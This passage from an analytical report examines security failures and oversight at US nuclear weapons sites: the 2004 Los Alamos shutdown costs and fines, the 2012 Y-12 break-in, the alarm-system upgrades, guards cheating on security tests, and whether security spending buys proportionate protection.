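Los Alamos estimated that its shutdown cost $121 million, and the NNSA gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO accepted neither figure as an accurate total because the laboratory had not recorded how much time its staff spent on the shutdown.

The laboratory started from each unit's daily labor cost and asked managers what share of the unit's work fell into each risk level. It stopped counting each share of the cost as work at that level restarted. The NNSA's accountants could not verify the managers' estimates, so they counted the unit's full cost until all its work had restarted. GAO illustrated the difference with a hypothetical unit that spends $10,000 a day on labor, with 40% of its work at low risk, 50% at moderate risk and 10% at high risk.

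| Stage of the restart | Daily cost, laboratory's method | Daily cost, NNSA's method |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stopped | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk work restarted | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low- and moderate-risk work restarted | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The laboratory's figure is too low, partly because it left out managers and other support staff once they had returned to work, even if the research they supported was still suspended. Including them would have raised the figure to about $155 million. The NNSA's figure is too high because most employees resumed some of their work within weeks. The laboratory said that correcting its time records from October 2004 onward would take 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million, and would probably not produce a more accurate figure.

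Most of the money in either estimate went on salaries that the government would have paid anyway, so the actual loss was research time. Some of that time was still useful, because scientists who could not run experiments wrote papers and caught up on other work. By the end of fiscal year 2005, almost all the programs had made up their delays, and the weapons program had changed only one major delivery date.

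The shutdown delayed a facility for taking apart surplus pits, and the NNSA estimated that the delay cost $14 million. The laboratory also canceled a training course for international nuclear inspectors, some of whom went into the field without it.

### How much of the cost the university bore

For fiscal year 2004 the NNSA rated the laboratory's operations "unsatisfactory", which cost the university $2.1 million. Linton Brooks, the agency's administrator, deducted just over $3 million more. The university received $2.9 million from the contract, a third of the maximum. It had earned $6.8 million the year before, according to The Spokesman-Review.

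The NNSA called this the largest fee reduction it had ever imposed on a national laboratory, but the reduction was small compared with the cost of the shutdown.

| Millions of dollars | Amount | Share of the laboratory's $121 million estimate | Share of the NNSA's $370 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee below the maximum | 5.8 | 5% | 2% |
| Fee below the maximum, plus all disputed costs | 20.1 | 17% | 5% |

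The NNSA did not want to reimburse $14.3 million of the costs, more than half of which was pay for the first two days of the shutdown. It was still negotiating with the university when GAO reported in November 2005. The government covered nearly everything else, which GAO thought reasonable because the contract allowed the laboratory to stop work over serious safety and security problems. If the university had had to pay the full cost, its managers might have hesitated to stop dangerous work the next time.

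### A new contractor

By then the government had already decided, after earlier security lapses and accounting errors, to put the Los Alamos contract out to bid. The university had run the laboratory since 1943 without competition. On June 1, 2006, a consortium called Los Alamos National Security took over. Its members were Bechtel, BWX Technologies, Washington Group International and the University of California.

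The university had lost sole control of the laboratory but was still part of the consortium that ran it. The consortium could have stayed until 2026 if it had earned every available extension, but by 2024 the laboratory was run by another group, Triad, which also includes the university. Losing a contract is the most serious financial penalty a contractor can face, but the government probably has few qualified replacements for an organization that has run a weapons laboratory for 60 years.

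### The documents found in 2006

In October 2006, four months after the change of contractor, Los Alamos police raided a methamphetamine laboratory in a private home, according to Physics Today's *DOE fines LANL managers* (2007). They found classified material from the weapons laboratory. A subcontractor's 22-year-old employee, hired to archive classified records, had taken it home. SC Media's *Los Alamos breach to cost University of California $2.8 million* reported that she had removed more than a thousand documents and stored others on a USB drive. She pleaded guilty in May 2007.

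That July the NNSA proposed fining the university $3 million and the new consortium $300,000. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman also ordered the consortium to correct its security problems. The university's fine was ten times as large even though the worker admitted to an incident on July 27, 2006, eight weeks after the university had handed over the laboratory. NNSA's *Final Notice of Violation* (2007) attributes the violation to security controls that the university had set up. That seems fair for a contractor that had run the laboratory for 63 years, though the consortium had also had time to notice that a temporary archivist could remove documents.

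The notice covered five violations. At the limit of $100,000 each, the fine would have been only $500,000, so the NNSA must have counted each day of some violations separately. The university first denied responsibility, arguing that the worker was a subcontractor's employee. In December 2007 it accepted responsibility and settled for $2.8 million, which it planned to pay from its income for managing the laboratory, according to the Daily Nexus.

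Whether a contractor had to pay a fine could depend on which rule it had broken. In February 2007, DOE cited the university for radiation exposures at Los Alamos and said the fine would have been $1.1 million had the law not exempted the university from safety fines when the violations occurred (Department of Energy, 2007).

The case also affected the NNSA's leadership. Brooks, who had cut the university's fee, left in January 2007 at Bodman's request. Later that month a House subcommittee asked Bodman whether more authority over the NNSA would have prevented the security breaches. He said no and blamed "the so-called culture at Los Alamos", according to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Department of Energy's Implementation of the National Nuclear Security Administration Act* (2008).

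### Fewer disks to lose

The clearest improvement at Los Alamos was in its control of classified disks, removable hard drives and similar items, and it had little to do with fines. The laboratory had more than 80,000 of these items in late 2003. It moved much of the information to secure networks and destroyed the originals, which cut the total to about 35,000 before the shutdown and 20,000 afterward. Security specialists kept the remaining items in 20 central libraries and counted them every day, later every week. The laboratory planned to get below 5,000 as its classified network grew.

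Employees have fewer chances to lose a disk when there are fewer disks, whatever they think of the rules. But the 2006 theft involved paper and a USB drive, which a count of registered disks would have missed. Moving files to a network also makes controls on copying and printing more important.

### Do penalties change behavior?

The argument for penalties is that contractors control the daily work and are best placed to find and fix problems. A fine or fee cut gets senior managers' attention, and DOE's leniency toward contractors that report their own violations gives them a reason to look for violations. In August 2025 the Kansas City plant's operator agreed to pay $102,375 over three incidents, including one in which classified information went outside its network's firewall. DOE considered the company's reporting and corrective work in agreeing to settle.

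After the 2004 fee cut, a university spokesman said, "We got walloped and unfortunately we deserved it", quoted in Government Executive's *Nuclear agency withholds more than $5 million from Los Alamos operator* (2005). He also said the university had corrected the problem. The archivist took the documents home about 18 months later.

Critics can point to how small the fines are. In November 2024 Sandia's operator agreed to pay $170,625 for letting a vendor use an unapproved Bluetooth device in a secure area. The Sandia and Kansas City payments total $273,000, which is less than the NNSA's annual protective force budget per guard. The published settlements also required corrective work, which may have cost the companies more than the payments did.

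Penalties can also give people a reason to hide mistakes, as Baker and Hamilton warned in 2000. Sandia had not identified the use of the Bluetooth device as a security incident, and DOE's enforcement office learned of it only because someone complained to the inspector general's hotline. Sandia may have misunderstood the rules, but the employees who falsified the disk records in 2004 were clearly hiding an error. DOE's leniency toward honest contractors does not help if workers are too afraid of losing their jobs to tell their managers about mistakes.

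A shutdown punishes many people who did nothing wrong. Some may decide to work elsewhere, and a laboratory can't easily replace an experienced weapons designer. This effect would be hard to measure at Los Alamos, because the change of contractor soon afterward gave people other reasons to leave.

The later record at Los Alamos does not show that penalties worked. GAO counted at least three serious safety incidents after the shutdown began. In one, an employee inhaled acid fumes and went to the hospital but did not tell management for seven weeks. Laboratory officials said that staff knew the rules but had long considered many of the precautions too cumbersome. In 2008, GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* still described the laboratory's inability to control classified information.

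This record suggests that a large fee cut was not enough to change habits at a laboratory of thousands of people within two years. It doesn't prove that the penalties failed, because there might have been even more incidents without them. The number of reported incidents is also a poor measure, because it rises when employees become more honest.

Enforcement has since become fairly mild. DOE concluded four information security cases in fiscal year 2025, two with the settlements at Sandia and Kansas City and two with warning letters to Los Alamos and Livermore, where employees had repeatedly brought prohibited items into secure areas. Los Alamos had blamed human error after a simplified review and had no procedure for confiscating a phone that turned out to contain classified information. A warning letter may be enough to fix a missing procedure, but it seems a weak response to repeated incidents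 at laboratories that hold warhead designs.

In September 2025, DOE also began investigating the Nevada site's contractor over classified information on unapproved computer systems (*Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC*, 2025). The Pantex investigation followed in July 2026.

The rules for these fines may expire. In May 2026 DOE issued a measure that would have ended 21 sets of regulations after a year unless it chose to extend them, including the rules on fines for mishandling classified information. DOE withdrew the measure on July 9 after public objections, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the rules lapsed, DOE could still reduce contractors' fees under separate contract clauses.

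## The 2012 break-in at Y-12 and the spending that followed

The government can use a contractor's fee to reward good security only if it knows how good the security is. The NNSA rated security at Y-12 "excellent" for fiscal year 2011, which helped the plant's operator, B&W Y-12, earn an incentive fee of $51 million, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013). Ten months after that fiscal year ended, three peace activists cut through the plant's fences and reached the wall of its uranium storage building before a guard saw them.

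Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. Tight budgets explain some of the failures, but most involved guards and equipment the plant already had.

### The night of July 28

Before dawn on July 28, 2012, Megan Rice, an 82-year-old Catholic nun, reached the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility with fellow activists Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed. The fullest public account is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). The inspector general counted three cut fences, though members of Congress put the number at four.

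The fences enclosed a strip of ground with sensors and cameras. The sensors worked and set off several alarms. An officer at a post inside the building, next to where the activists came in, checked the strip with a camera that could turn and zoom. NNSA rules allowed only fixed cameras for this, because an intruder can see which way a moving one is pointing. The activists appeared on the officer's screen as they broke in, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.

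The activists spray-painted the building, splashed it with human blood and beat on the wall with a hammer. Officers mistook them for maintenance workers, who they said often arrived unannounced in the dark.

The first patrol officer to respond got his orders by cell phone, although the rules called for encrypted radio. He stayed in his vehicle for a while, answering a call from a supervisor, and said he noticed the activists only when they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon, and he let them take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor then arrived and took control, and the plant locked down its whole protected area. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* gives the guard's response time as 20 minutes.

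The guards might have lost most of the time the fences were meant to give them, because nobody recognized the alarms as real until the activists were at the last barrier. The activists never got inside the building, which is extremely strong, so the break-in doesn't show that anyone could have stolen uranium.

### False alarms and broken cameras

Representative Loretta Sanchez told the House hearing that Y-12 had hundreds of false alarms a day. Even 200 a day would be one every seven minutes, and an operator who has checked dozens of them in a shift will probably expect the next one to be false too.

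The operator on duty was also still getting used to a new alarm system. Y-12 had switched to Argus in May 2012, according to *Security Upgrade Project Wrapped up at Y-12* (Schneider, 2014). Most people found the old system's touch screen easier to use. The plant had changed the technology without updating its written instructions for responding to alarms. Even so, the NNSA said that Argus received every alarm that night.

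Operators are supposed to use cameras to check whether an alarm is real. A fixed camera covering the place where the activists came in had been out of service for about six months. Another security feature would probably have caught them as soon as they entered the strip, but it was also broken, and nobody knew for how long. Staff tested such equipment only by checking that it was sending a signal.

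Y-12 had classed its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", which allowed the plant to delay repairs. Pantex, a plant with a similar mission, classed its cameras as critical. DOE required sites to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but the NNSA's own policy set no deadline. A manager at Y-12 said the plant allowed five to ten days for critical items, then admitted this was only a goal.

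While security equipment was broken, the plant used "compensatory measures", which usually meant sending a guard to check each alarm in the affected area. This can work for a day or two, but at Y-12 some of these measures had become permanent. Guards starting a shift were not told which equipment was broken and often found out only when they tried to use it.

### Why the reports looked good

Contractor managers and federal officials both received a daily list of faulty equipment, but neither group worked out what the combined faults meant for a building's security.

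The NNSA's local office sent headquarters favorable quarterly reports based on the contractors' self-assessments. B&W wrote the first draft of its own annual evaluation. Federal staff told investigators they could not make the contractor repair a fault if it had identified the problem and put a stopgap in place. Gregory Friedman, the inspector general, told Congress in February 2013 that some called this approach "eyes on, hands off".

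Warnings had come from outside this system. Sanchez cited a Washington Post report that DOE's independent inspectors had found broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards at Y-12 two years before the break-in. But an inspection in May 2012 found that the plant had a high probability of detecting intruders. The alarms did go off in July, but the inspection had covered only the alarm system, so it could not have shown whether guards would respond.

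Two companies also divided responsibility for security. B&W ran the plant and maintained the cameras and alarms, while WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with the NNSA. As a result, the guards had no authority over the people who repaired the cameras they relied on.

Using separate contractors to guard and operate Y-12 had caused problems before the break-in. In 2006 the inspector general found that the gun ports in 90 new concrete barriers were too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guard contractor had information that could have corrected the measurements before construction but never sent it to the operating contractor, and the plant had to modify the ports.

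### Was Y-12 short of money?

Contractor officials blamed tight federal funding for some of the weaknesses. These are the main sums involved:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $150 million | Planned security spending at Y-12 in fiscal year 2012 |
| $85 million | The security upgrade then under way, over several years |
| About $12 million | One year's cost of 70 guard jobs that the plant planned to cut |
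| $51 million | B&W's incentive fee for fiscal year 2011 |

Friedman said that DOE spent nearly $700 million a year on almost 4,000 guards, or about $175,000 each. At that estimated cost per guard, the planned job cuts would have saved about 8% of Y-12's security budget.

There is evidence that security at Y-12 was underfunded. In December 2011 the NNSA told its sites to plan for less security money. The guard contractor at Y-12 responded by ending nightly patrols inside the protected area and reducing its roving patrols. According to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014), which describes a review by DOE inspectors, headquarters also wanted fewer alarm technicians when Y-12 was asking for more. The plant moved maintenance workers to help install the Argus security system, and the repair backlog grew.

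The NNSA had also dropped a planned barrier around the storage building during construction. One official thought the building was strong enough without it, but others said the NNSA left it out to save money. The inspector general judged that a barrier like those elsewhere at Y-12 would have slowed the activists and might have stopped them.

A lack of money is a less convincing explanation for the other failures. One broken camera only needed switching back on and the other took 24 hours to repair, according to an account of a separate House hearing by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The plant was spending about $410,000 a day on security at the time. The officers who missed the activists on a screen or silenced an alarm were at their posts, and the 70 guards had not yet left, so their planned departure can't explain the poor response.

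Hiring more technicians would have helped with the backlog at little expense. Ten of them at a hypothetical $200,000 each would have cost $2 million a year, or 1.3% of the security budget. Neile Miller, the NNSA's deputy administrator, told Congress that stopgaps were often cheaper than repairs and that the contractor, B&W, didn't have enough incentive to fix things quickly.

Y-12 relied on guards to make up for broken equipment even as it reduced patrols. Headquarters justified lower budgets partly by pointing to new technology, but installing that technology at Y-12 was delaying repairs to existing equipment. DOE's inspectors found that the contractors' incentives either favored finishing projects early and under budget or rewarded inadequate work.

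Poor management is therefore the better explanation for the break-in, although a shortage of money made it worse. The government had bought cameras and alarms and hired guards, but it had not made anyone keep the equipment working or check that the guards used it properly. Under the same contracts and oversight, a larger budget might only have bought more equipment that the plant failed to maintain.

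### What the government changed

Y-12 suspended nuclear operations while its staff took extra security training. Operations resumed after two and a half weeks, according to POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in Y-12 Security Debacle*. The NNSA put the cost at about $2.9 million, mostly pay for people who couldn't do their normal jobs. B&W still met its main targets for the year. The 2004 Los Alamos shutdown cost at least 40 times as much because it stopped far more work for far longer.

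The plant repaired its cameras, increased patrols, reduced false alarms and began adding barriers around the storage building. It also canceled the planned cuts to the guard force. These measures dealt directly with the causes of the break-in, though one repaired camera failed again within days.

Six senior managers at the two contractors retired or lost their positions at Y-12. Five members of the guard force were fired, demoted or suspended without pay, and the NNSA reassigned two federal security officials. Michael Turner, who chaired the hearing, complained that the only person he knew to have been fired was the officer who first responded. That officer had handled the intrusion badly, but he did not decide how quickly broken cameras were repaired. POGO blamed wider failures and wanted him reinstated.

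The NNSA quickly made the guard company a subcontractor of B&W, which ended the subcontract that autumn. The agency also cut B&W's fee. In 2014, Consolidated Nuclear Security took over Y-12 and Pantex under a new joint contract that included the guards and barred the operator from subcontracting security.

The NNSA accepted that putting one company in charge would probably cost more. The change was still sensible because a single manager could now weigh the cost of repairing a camera against the cost of posting a guard. Friedman suggested going further by combining DOE's guard contracts, which numbered at least 25, or making the guards federal employees. This could reduce administrative costs and let guards move between sites for promotion.

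DOE also promised to withdraw NNSA security policies that were weaker than its own. Those policies had let the contractor at Y-12 accept security risks on the government's behalf without effective federal review. Under the current rules, only a federal official may accept such risks.

The break-in does not seem to have led to a lasting increase in Y-12's security budget after inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, the $150 million planned for 2012 would be equivalent to about $234 million in 2027, slightly more than the $227.6 million the NNSA has requested for that year, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs.

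In May 2013 a federal jury convicted the three activists of sabotage and damaging government property. Rice received a sentence of almost three years, and the two men received just over five. An appeals court overturned the sabotage convictions in May 2015 because prosecutors had not shown that the activists meant to interfere with national defense. All three left prison that month.

### The leaked guard test

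A month after the break-in, DOE sent inspectors to Y-12 to test the guards' skills and knowledge. At about 11 p.m. on August 29, one inspector found a copy of the next day's written test, with the answers, in the patrol vehicle of the guard supervisor escorting him.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how the security test reached the guards. DOE's inspectors had sent it by encrypted email to B&W and the local NNSA office, asking them to check it for accuracy. B&W forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, who sent it to two officers. One of them emailed it to the shift captains as a study aid, and it then spread to lieutenants and ordinary guards.

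Everyone at the guard company denied any intent to cheat. The inspector general had no direct evidence against them but doubted their account, partly because the document was clearly marked as a test. The officer who emailed it to the captains had also warned that guards should not have the questions "in hand during an audit". The company later gave B&W two versions of his message, one without those words. The company fired the officer, who said he had considered changing the message, decided against it and then printed the wrong version by accident.

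Weak federal oversight contributed to the leak, as it had to the break-in. The federal security official who received the test said it wasn't his job to comment on it, so the company whose guards were taking the test reviewed it instead. The NNSA disagreed that its oversight was to blame and said that a contractor official had abused a position of trust. Both explanations may be right, since the official could not have passed on a test that B&W had never received. DOE rewrote the test before the guards took it, but a B&W official admitted handling similar material in the same way at another site.

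### Argus and the unfinished upgrade

Argus's main functions are controlling access, detecting intruders and managing incidents, according to HigherGov's *NNSA ARGUS*. Sensors on fences and doors send signals through wiring cabinets to computers in a central alarm station, with a second station as backup. An operator sees the alarm on a map, checks it on camera and sends a guard if necessary. Argus is also meant to read badges and control which doors each employee may open.

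The NNSA had already chosen Argus as its standard system in 2004, after the inspector general urged DOE to integrate its access controls, although POGO described the upgrade at Y-12 as a result of the break-in. The project finished in 2013. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that it had met its schedule, budget and all formal requirements but did not give the plant the integrated system that the NNSA had ordered.

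The NNSA had reduced the scope of the project to save money, so Y-12 connected its new security system, Argus, to its old sensors and wiring cabinets. Argus was more sensitive than the system it replaced, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25% when it was switched on. Between May 2012 and July 2014, they made up more than 35% of the alarms that operators handled in an average month.

Argus controlled access to only about 1% of the site's buildings. Y-12 spent more than $1 million upgrading a separate identity system for areas with nuclear material, but the two systems could not work together. The maps on the operators' screens were cluttered with details such as parking lots, and their labels didn't match those on the old system.

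Guards had complained about such problems before Argus went live, and by October 2011 they had listed almost 200, including 36 they considered critical. Managers put off dealing with them until after the switch and asked security officials not to raise them at daily project meetings. Managers argued that they had to balance performance against finishing on time. The inspector general did not consider this a reasonable trade-off. Nearly half of the significant problems were still unresolved when the auditors looked.

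It is hard to say how much money the NNSA saved, because sources give different budgets for the project.

| Measure | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Program cost reported in 2012 | 85 |
| Money the NNSA made available, according to the 2015 audit | 80 |
| Initial budget, according to Schneider | 72 |
| Actual cost | 51.8 |
| Estimated cost of a complete system, from a review begun in late 2012 | About 300 |

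POGO noted that the NNSA had spent less than 65% of the money available and concluded that the agency lacked discipline more than funds. The NNSA attributed most of the savings to efficient work and said it had not needed its contingency fund. The unspent $28 million could have replaced some of the old sensors, but it would have covered less than a tenth of the $300 million. The NNSA also said that the cost of finishing the system was unknown.

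Until the NNSA could pay for the remaining work, Y-12 planned to make up for the shortcomings with extra staff, the same kind of stopgap that had failed in 2012. The extra staff would come at significant cost.

### Caerus

HigherGov's *NNSA Caerus* describes Caerus, the planned replacement for Argus, as having new field panels, commercial equipment for video and entry control, and stronger protection against hackers. Its modular design should make it easier to maintain and to update with new technology. The Department of Energy wants more money for Caerus in 2027, partly to connect it to counter-drone equipment, but does not publish a separate amount for it.

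Caerus will also work with sites' existing equipment, so they can change over without a gap in protection. This should also spread out the cost. But Y-12's experience with Argus shows the risk of connecting a new system to old sensors. A site that installs Caerus but puts off replacing worn-out sensors could have a similar rise in false alarms. At Y-12, the new sensors from the West End project should reduce that risk.

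DOE is still installing Argus at some sites while it develops the replacement. The Department of Energy's *L-Area will replace the Electronic Safeguards and Security system* (2025) announced an Argus installation at Savannah River. Waiting for the new system could leave a site with even older equipment for years, so buying Argus now may be reasonable even though it is due for replacement.

### Federal oversight since the break-in

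New equipment does not make federal officials act on the faults they see. In 2014 GAO found that the NNSA's oversight had changed little since the break-in, according to The Washington Times (2014). The new contract had put one company in charge of security at Y-12, but the NNSA still had to check that company's work.

The NNSA may now have fewer people to follow up on reports of broken equipment. Lawrence (2026), in *America's security depends on people, not just technology*, cites a GAO finding that staff cuts had more than offset the agency's recent hiring. The security office at one location lost about 40% of its employees. In 2012, federal staff at Y-12 received a daily list of broken equipment and did not act on it. A smaller office would find it harder to act on such a list, even if its staff now have the authority to order repairs.

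## Testing whether the spending buys proportionate protection

In 2012, three protesters reached the uranium building at Y-12 despite its guards, cameras and alarms. The size of a security budget is therefore a poor measure of the protection it buys. Spending is proportionate if the last dollar lowers the expected loss by at least a dollar. If nobody can estimate the chance of an attack, a weaker test is whether the site meets a fixed standard at the lowest cost.

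### Why rare attacks make the first test hard

At the invented site used earlier to explain the risk formula, a successful attack would do $50 billion of damage. Suppose one more guard post, costing about $1.5 million a year, raises the chance of defeating an attack by one percentage point. Whether the post is worth the money depends on how often attacks occur.

| Chance of an attack each year | Expected loss the post prevents each year | Chance of 75 years without an attack |
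|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 million | 47% |
| 0.3% | $1.5 million | 80% |
| 0.1% | $0.5 million | 93% |

The post breaks even at 0.3% a year, or roughly one attack every 330 years. But 75 years without an attack would be unsurprising at any of these rates, so the site's own history can't show whether the post is worth its cost. If eight such sites each went 75 years without an attack, the 1% rate would look very unlikely. That record still wouldn't rule out either of the lower rates, and the post pays for itself at only one of them.

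The guards may also be the reason for the years without an attack. If they deter attackers, cutting a site's guard force because there have been no attacks might soon lead to one.

Estimates of the damage vary even more. POGO warned in 2001 that a nuclear explosion at one of the sites could kill or injure millions of people. At $5 trillion in damage, the same post would pay for itself even if attackers came only once in 33,000 years. Changing assumptions like these can make almost any guard force look worth the money or wasteful.

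DOE in effect uses the second test, with the design basis threat as its standard. The remaining practical questions are whether the guards can defeat the assumed attackers and whether something cheaper would work as well.

### How a mock attack works

The most realistic security test is a force-on-force exercise, in which guards defend a building against a mock attacking team, sometimes drawn from US special forces. Everyone wears laser equipment that registers simulated fatal shots, and anyone hit is out of the exercise.

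Sites run most of their scenarios on a computer and test only some live, because live tests are expensive. Each live test at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). That is still little compared with the cost of guards. At the time, the NNSA expected to spend more than $251 million a year on its guard forces, while ten tests would have cost Y-12 at most $850,000.

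The test results are classified because they would show an attacker which approach works. DOE can disclose a weakness after fixing it, so the public record consists mostly of old failures, with no full list of tests to compare them with.

### The claim that sites failed more than half the time

POGO claimed in 2001 that the government failed to protect the material in more than 50% of these tests. The group relied on people who had run them, and the exact figure was classified. Its contributors included a former special assistant to Energy Secretary Richardson and a security analyst whom DOE had hired. It gave several examples:

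- At Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, Navy SEALs got through a chain-link fence unnoticed and took enough plutonium for several bombs. The guards discovered them only as they were leaving.
- At Los Alamos, an Army team carried off enough uranium for numerous weapons in a garden cart.
- In December 1998 the force that protects nuclear convoys lost six exercises out of seven.
- In later tests at Rocky Flats, an alarm warning of a nuclear chain reaction sent employees running from the building. Guards "shot" the employees and one another, then counted the tests as successes because all the attackers had died.

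DOE argued that the garden cart attack was unfair. POGO also quotes a complaint from inside the department that the standard assumed a terrorist "about thirteen feet in height". The objection has some force. Testers look for weak points and choose when to strike, so a 50% failure rate in tests does not mean that half of all real attacks would succeed. A site might also pass every test because its tests are easy.

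Some of the bias, however, made the guards look more effective than they were. DOE's own oversight office complained that security plans usually left out weapons terrorists could easily get, such as smoke, grenades and armor-piercing ammunition.

The convoy results are hard to explain by bad luck, because a force that won half its fights would lose six or more out of seven only about one time in 16. POGO blamed inadequate weapons, too few people and poor tactics. The wider claim is plausible for the late 1990s, but nobody outside the government can check it. It is also weak evidence about today's guards, because DOE has since changed their training and equipment.

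### Tests that guards knew about in advance

On June 26, 2003, Y-12 ran four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them, and the guards won all four. The federal site manager became suspicious and asked for an inquiry. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that two of the guards taking part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did, but the inspectors called the results tainted.

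The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had leaked details of tests since the mid-1980s, including the building and wall that the attackers would choose. Some described other tricks:

- Guards took the batteries out of their laser equipment or covered its sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline, so that nobody could "kill" them.
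- Managers replaced weaker guards with the best-prepared ones.
- Six or seven extra armed guards stood by who would not normally have been available.

The inspectors found the testimony credible but had no documents to support it. Two employees of Wackenhut, the guard contractor, denied leaking anything. They said the company trained guards to defend the most vulnerable places, which were also the most likely targets in a test, so a guard could mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. That might explain some of the testimony, but not the claims about disabled batteries, though one of the employees said that guards who were caught tampering years earlier had been corrected.

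Some advance knowledge of a test is legitimate. DOE made its *Protective Force Inspectors Guide* (2005) available to the sites, so guards could find out how inspectors would judge them, but they were not supposed to know in advance which wall to watch.

Wackenhut helped plan the tests, supplied the defenders and earned a fee that depended partly on how well it protected the site. The inspectors asked DOE to consider whether the same company should help plan the tests and supply the defenders. The NNSA agreed with the findings and promised changes, but nine years later guards at Y-12 had the answers to a written test in advance.

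If guards at other sites also had inside information, a failure rate above 50 percent would be more alarming, because the sites would have failed that often despite having an advantage.

### Livermore's perfect score

At Livermore, the contractor's self-assessments and the local federal office's yearly survey gave a much more favorable picture of security than a 2008 headquarters inspection did.

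The federal office rated Livermore's security 100% satisfactory in September 2007. In March 2008 DOE agreed to hold the laboratory to the 2003 threat standard instead of the more demanding 2005 version, because its plutonium was due to leave. The money for planned upgrades went toward removing the material. This was a sensible use of the least-cost test, provided the guards could meet the lower standard.

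A month later, inspectors from headquarters found that they could not. GAO reported that the guards performed poorly against the 2003 threat and that Livermore received the lowest possible rating in two of seven areas, guard performance and the protection of classified material. POGO's *Livermore Mock Terrorists Exercise Ends in Debacle* describes mock attackers who defeated the guards and reached simulated nuclear material. The guards failed to meet Livermore's standard because they lost the fight. The standard let attackers touch the material if guards then stopped them.

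The NNSA acknowledged "several areas needing improvement", according to Lobsenz. An official told The Washington Times (2008) that no material was at risk and that security at the site "remains strong". The laboratory reassigned some staff and sped up training.

The inspection produced 54 findings. One DOE official told GAO that Livermore's self-assessments and the federal surveys were "broken" and had missed even easy problems, including technical faults in an important weapon the guards used. DOE had criticized the laboratory's vulnerability assessments in 1999, and the laboratory had fixed them by 2000, but inspectors found them deficient again in 2008.

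Livermore's guards had passed a full exercise in December 2006, 16 months before they failed another. This suggests that either test results can go out of date quickly or one test was much easier than the other.

### What the National Academies made of risk analysis

DOE's cost of securing nuclear weapons and material rose from $550 million in 2002 to around $930 million in 2010, according to *Risk-based approaches to security at DOE nuclear weapons facilities* (2011). Congress wanted to know whether better mathematics could control this spending, so it had the NNSA ask the National Academies whether probabilistic methods would work for weapons sites, and at what cost.

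Probabilistic risk assessment comes from industries such as nuclear power. Engineers list the ways a system can fail, estimate how likely each failure is and combine the results. If two pumps each fail 1 time in 100, for unrelated reasons, both will fail together 1 time in 10,000. But an attacker might wait to disable one pump until the other is under repair, and then the failures would no longer be unrelated.

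*Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems*, a 2011 National Research Council report, advised against designing security this way "at this time", mainly because nobody had a sound basis for listing the strategies attackers might use or estimating the chance that each would succeed. More precise calculations would not help if their inputs were guesses.

The committee did support some of the techniques that go with the method. It wanted DOE to study each site as a whole system, imagine a wider range of attacks, and keep track of what an attacker could find out about the site. Studying the whole system matters because security measures can depend on one another. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of intruders and a patrol catches half of the rest, so that together they should catch 95%. But if the patrol relies on the alarm station for directions, one fault at the station could disable both.

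The committee thought DOE's emphasis on some protective measures over others was "out of balance", and that this could waste money and hide weaknesses. The public summary doesn't identify the favored measures. Guards are the obvious candidate because they take the largest share of the budget, but the government does not release the version with the detailed findings, so readers can't check the committee's judgment.

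One member dissented, mainly to stress that a single body should have both the responsibility and the authority for security. The study did not cover the protection of classified information on computers, so it could not compare spending on guards with spending on cybersecurity.

The committee concluded that no risk method can determine how much nuclear security should cost, because the government has to decide how much risk it will accept. This seems right, and it applies to the break-even table above as much as to DOE's calculations. Such calculations can still show which assumption the decision depends on.

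### What auditors can and cannot compare

Auditors have looked for waste in the guard forces for decades. *The Management and Cost of the Department of Energy's Protective Forces*, from the DOE Office of Inspector General, included findings on efficiency and on standardizing supplies and equipment when DOE still had more than 5,600 guards. Auditors can establish what guards cost more easily than what the money achieves.

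The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported in 2003 that the NNSA's sites had increased their authorized guard positions by 17% after September 11, 2001, to 2,319, while the expected annual cost rose by 67%. The cost per position therefore rose by about 43%, to $108,000. At 3% annual inflation, that would be about $220,000 in 2027. The NNSA's 2027 request works out at up to $313,000 per officer, about 40% more.

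The two figures may not cover the same things, since the 2027 line includes buildings and equipment. Today's guards may also be better trained and armed. But there is no published measure of performance to compare with the cost, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase bought better protection.

DOE has sometimes asked for money before it knew what it needed. In 2004 its officials told GAO that the sites' budget figures for the following year were generally poor, because most sites had not finished assessing their vulnerabilities against the new threat.

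Audits have also found guard forces that were less ready than one would expect from their size. In 2005 GAO interviewed 105 guards at five DOE sites outside the NNSA, and 66 said their radios were not always dependable. DOE did not require individual guards to take part in force-on-force tests, which are mock attacks, and did not require sites to track who had.

The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that some guards at Oak Ridge worked more than the 60 hours a week that DOE considered safe, and that some signed attendance sheets for refresher training they had never received. Wackenhut replied that meeting DOE's minimum qualifications mattered more than hours of training. That could justify a shorter course, but it does not excuse false records. An official who relied on those sheets would have believed that the guards had received all the training DOE paid for.

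### Fewer people to check

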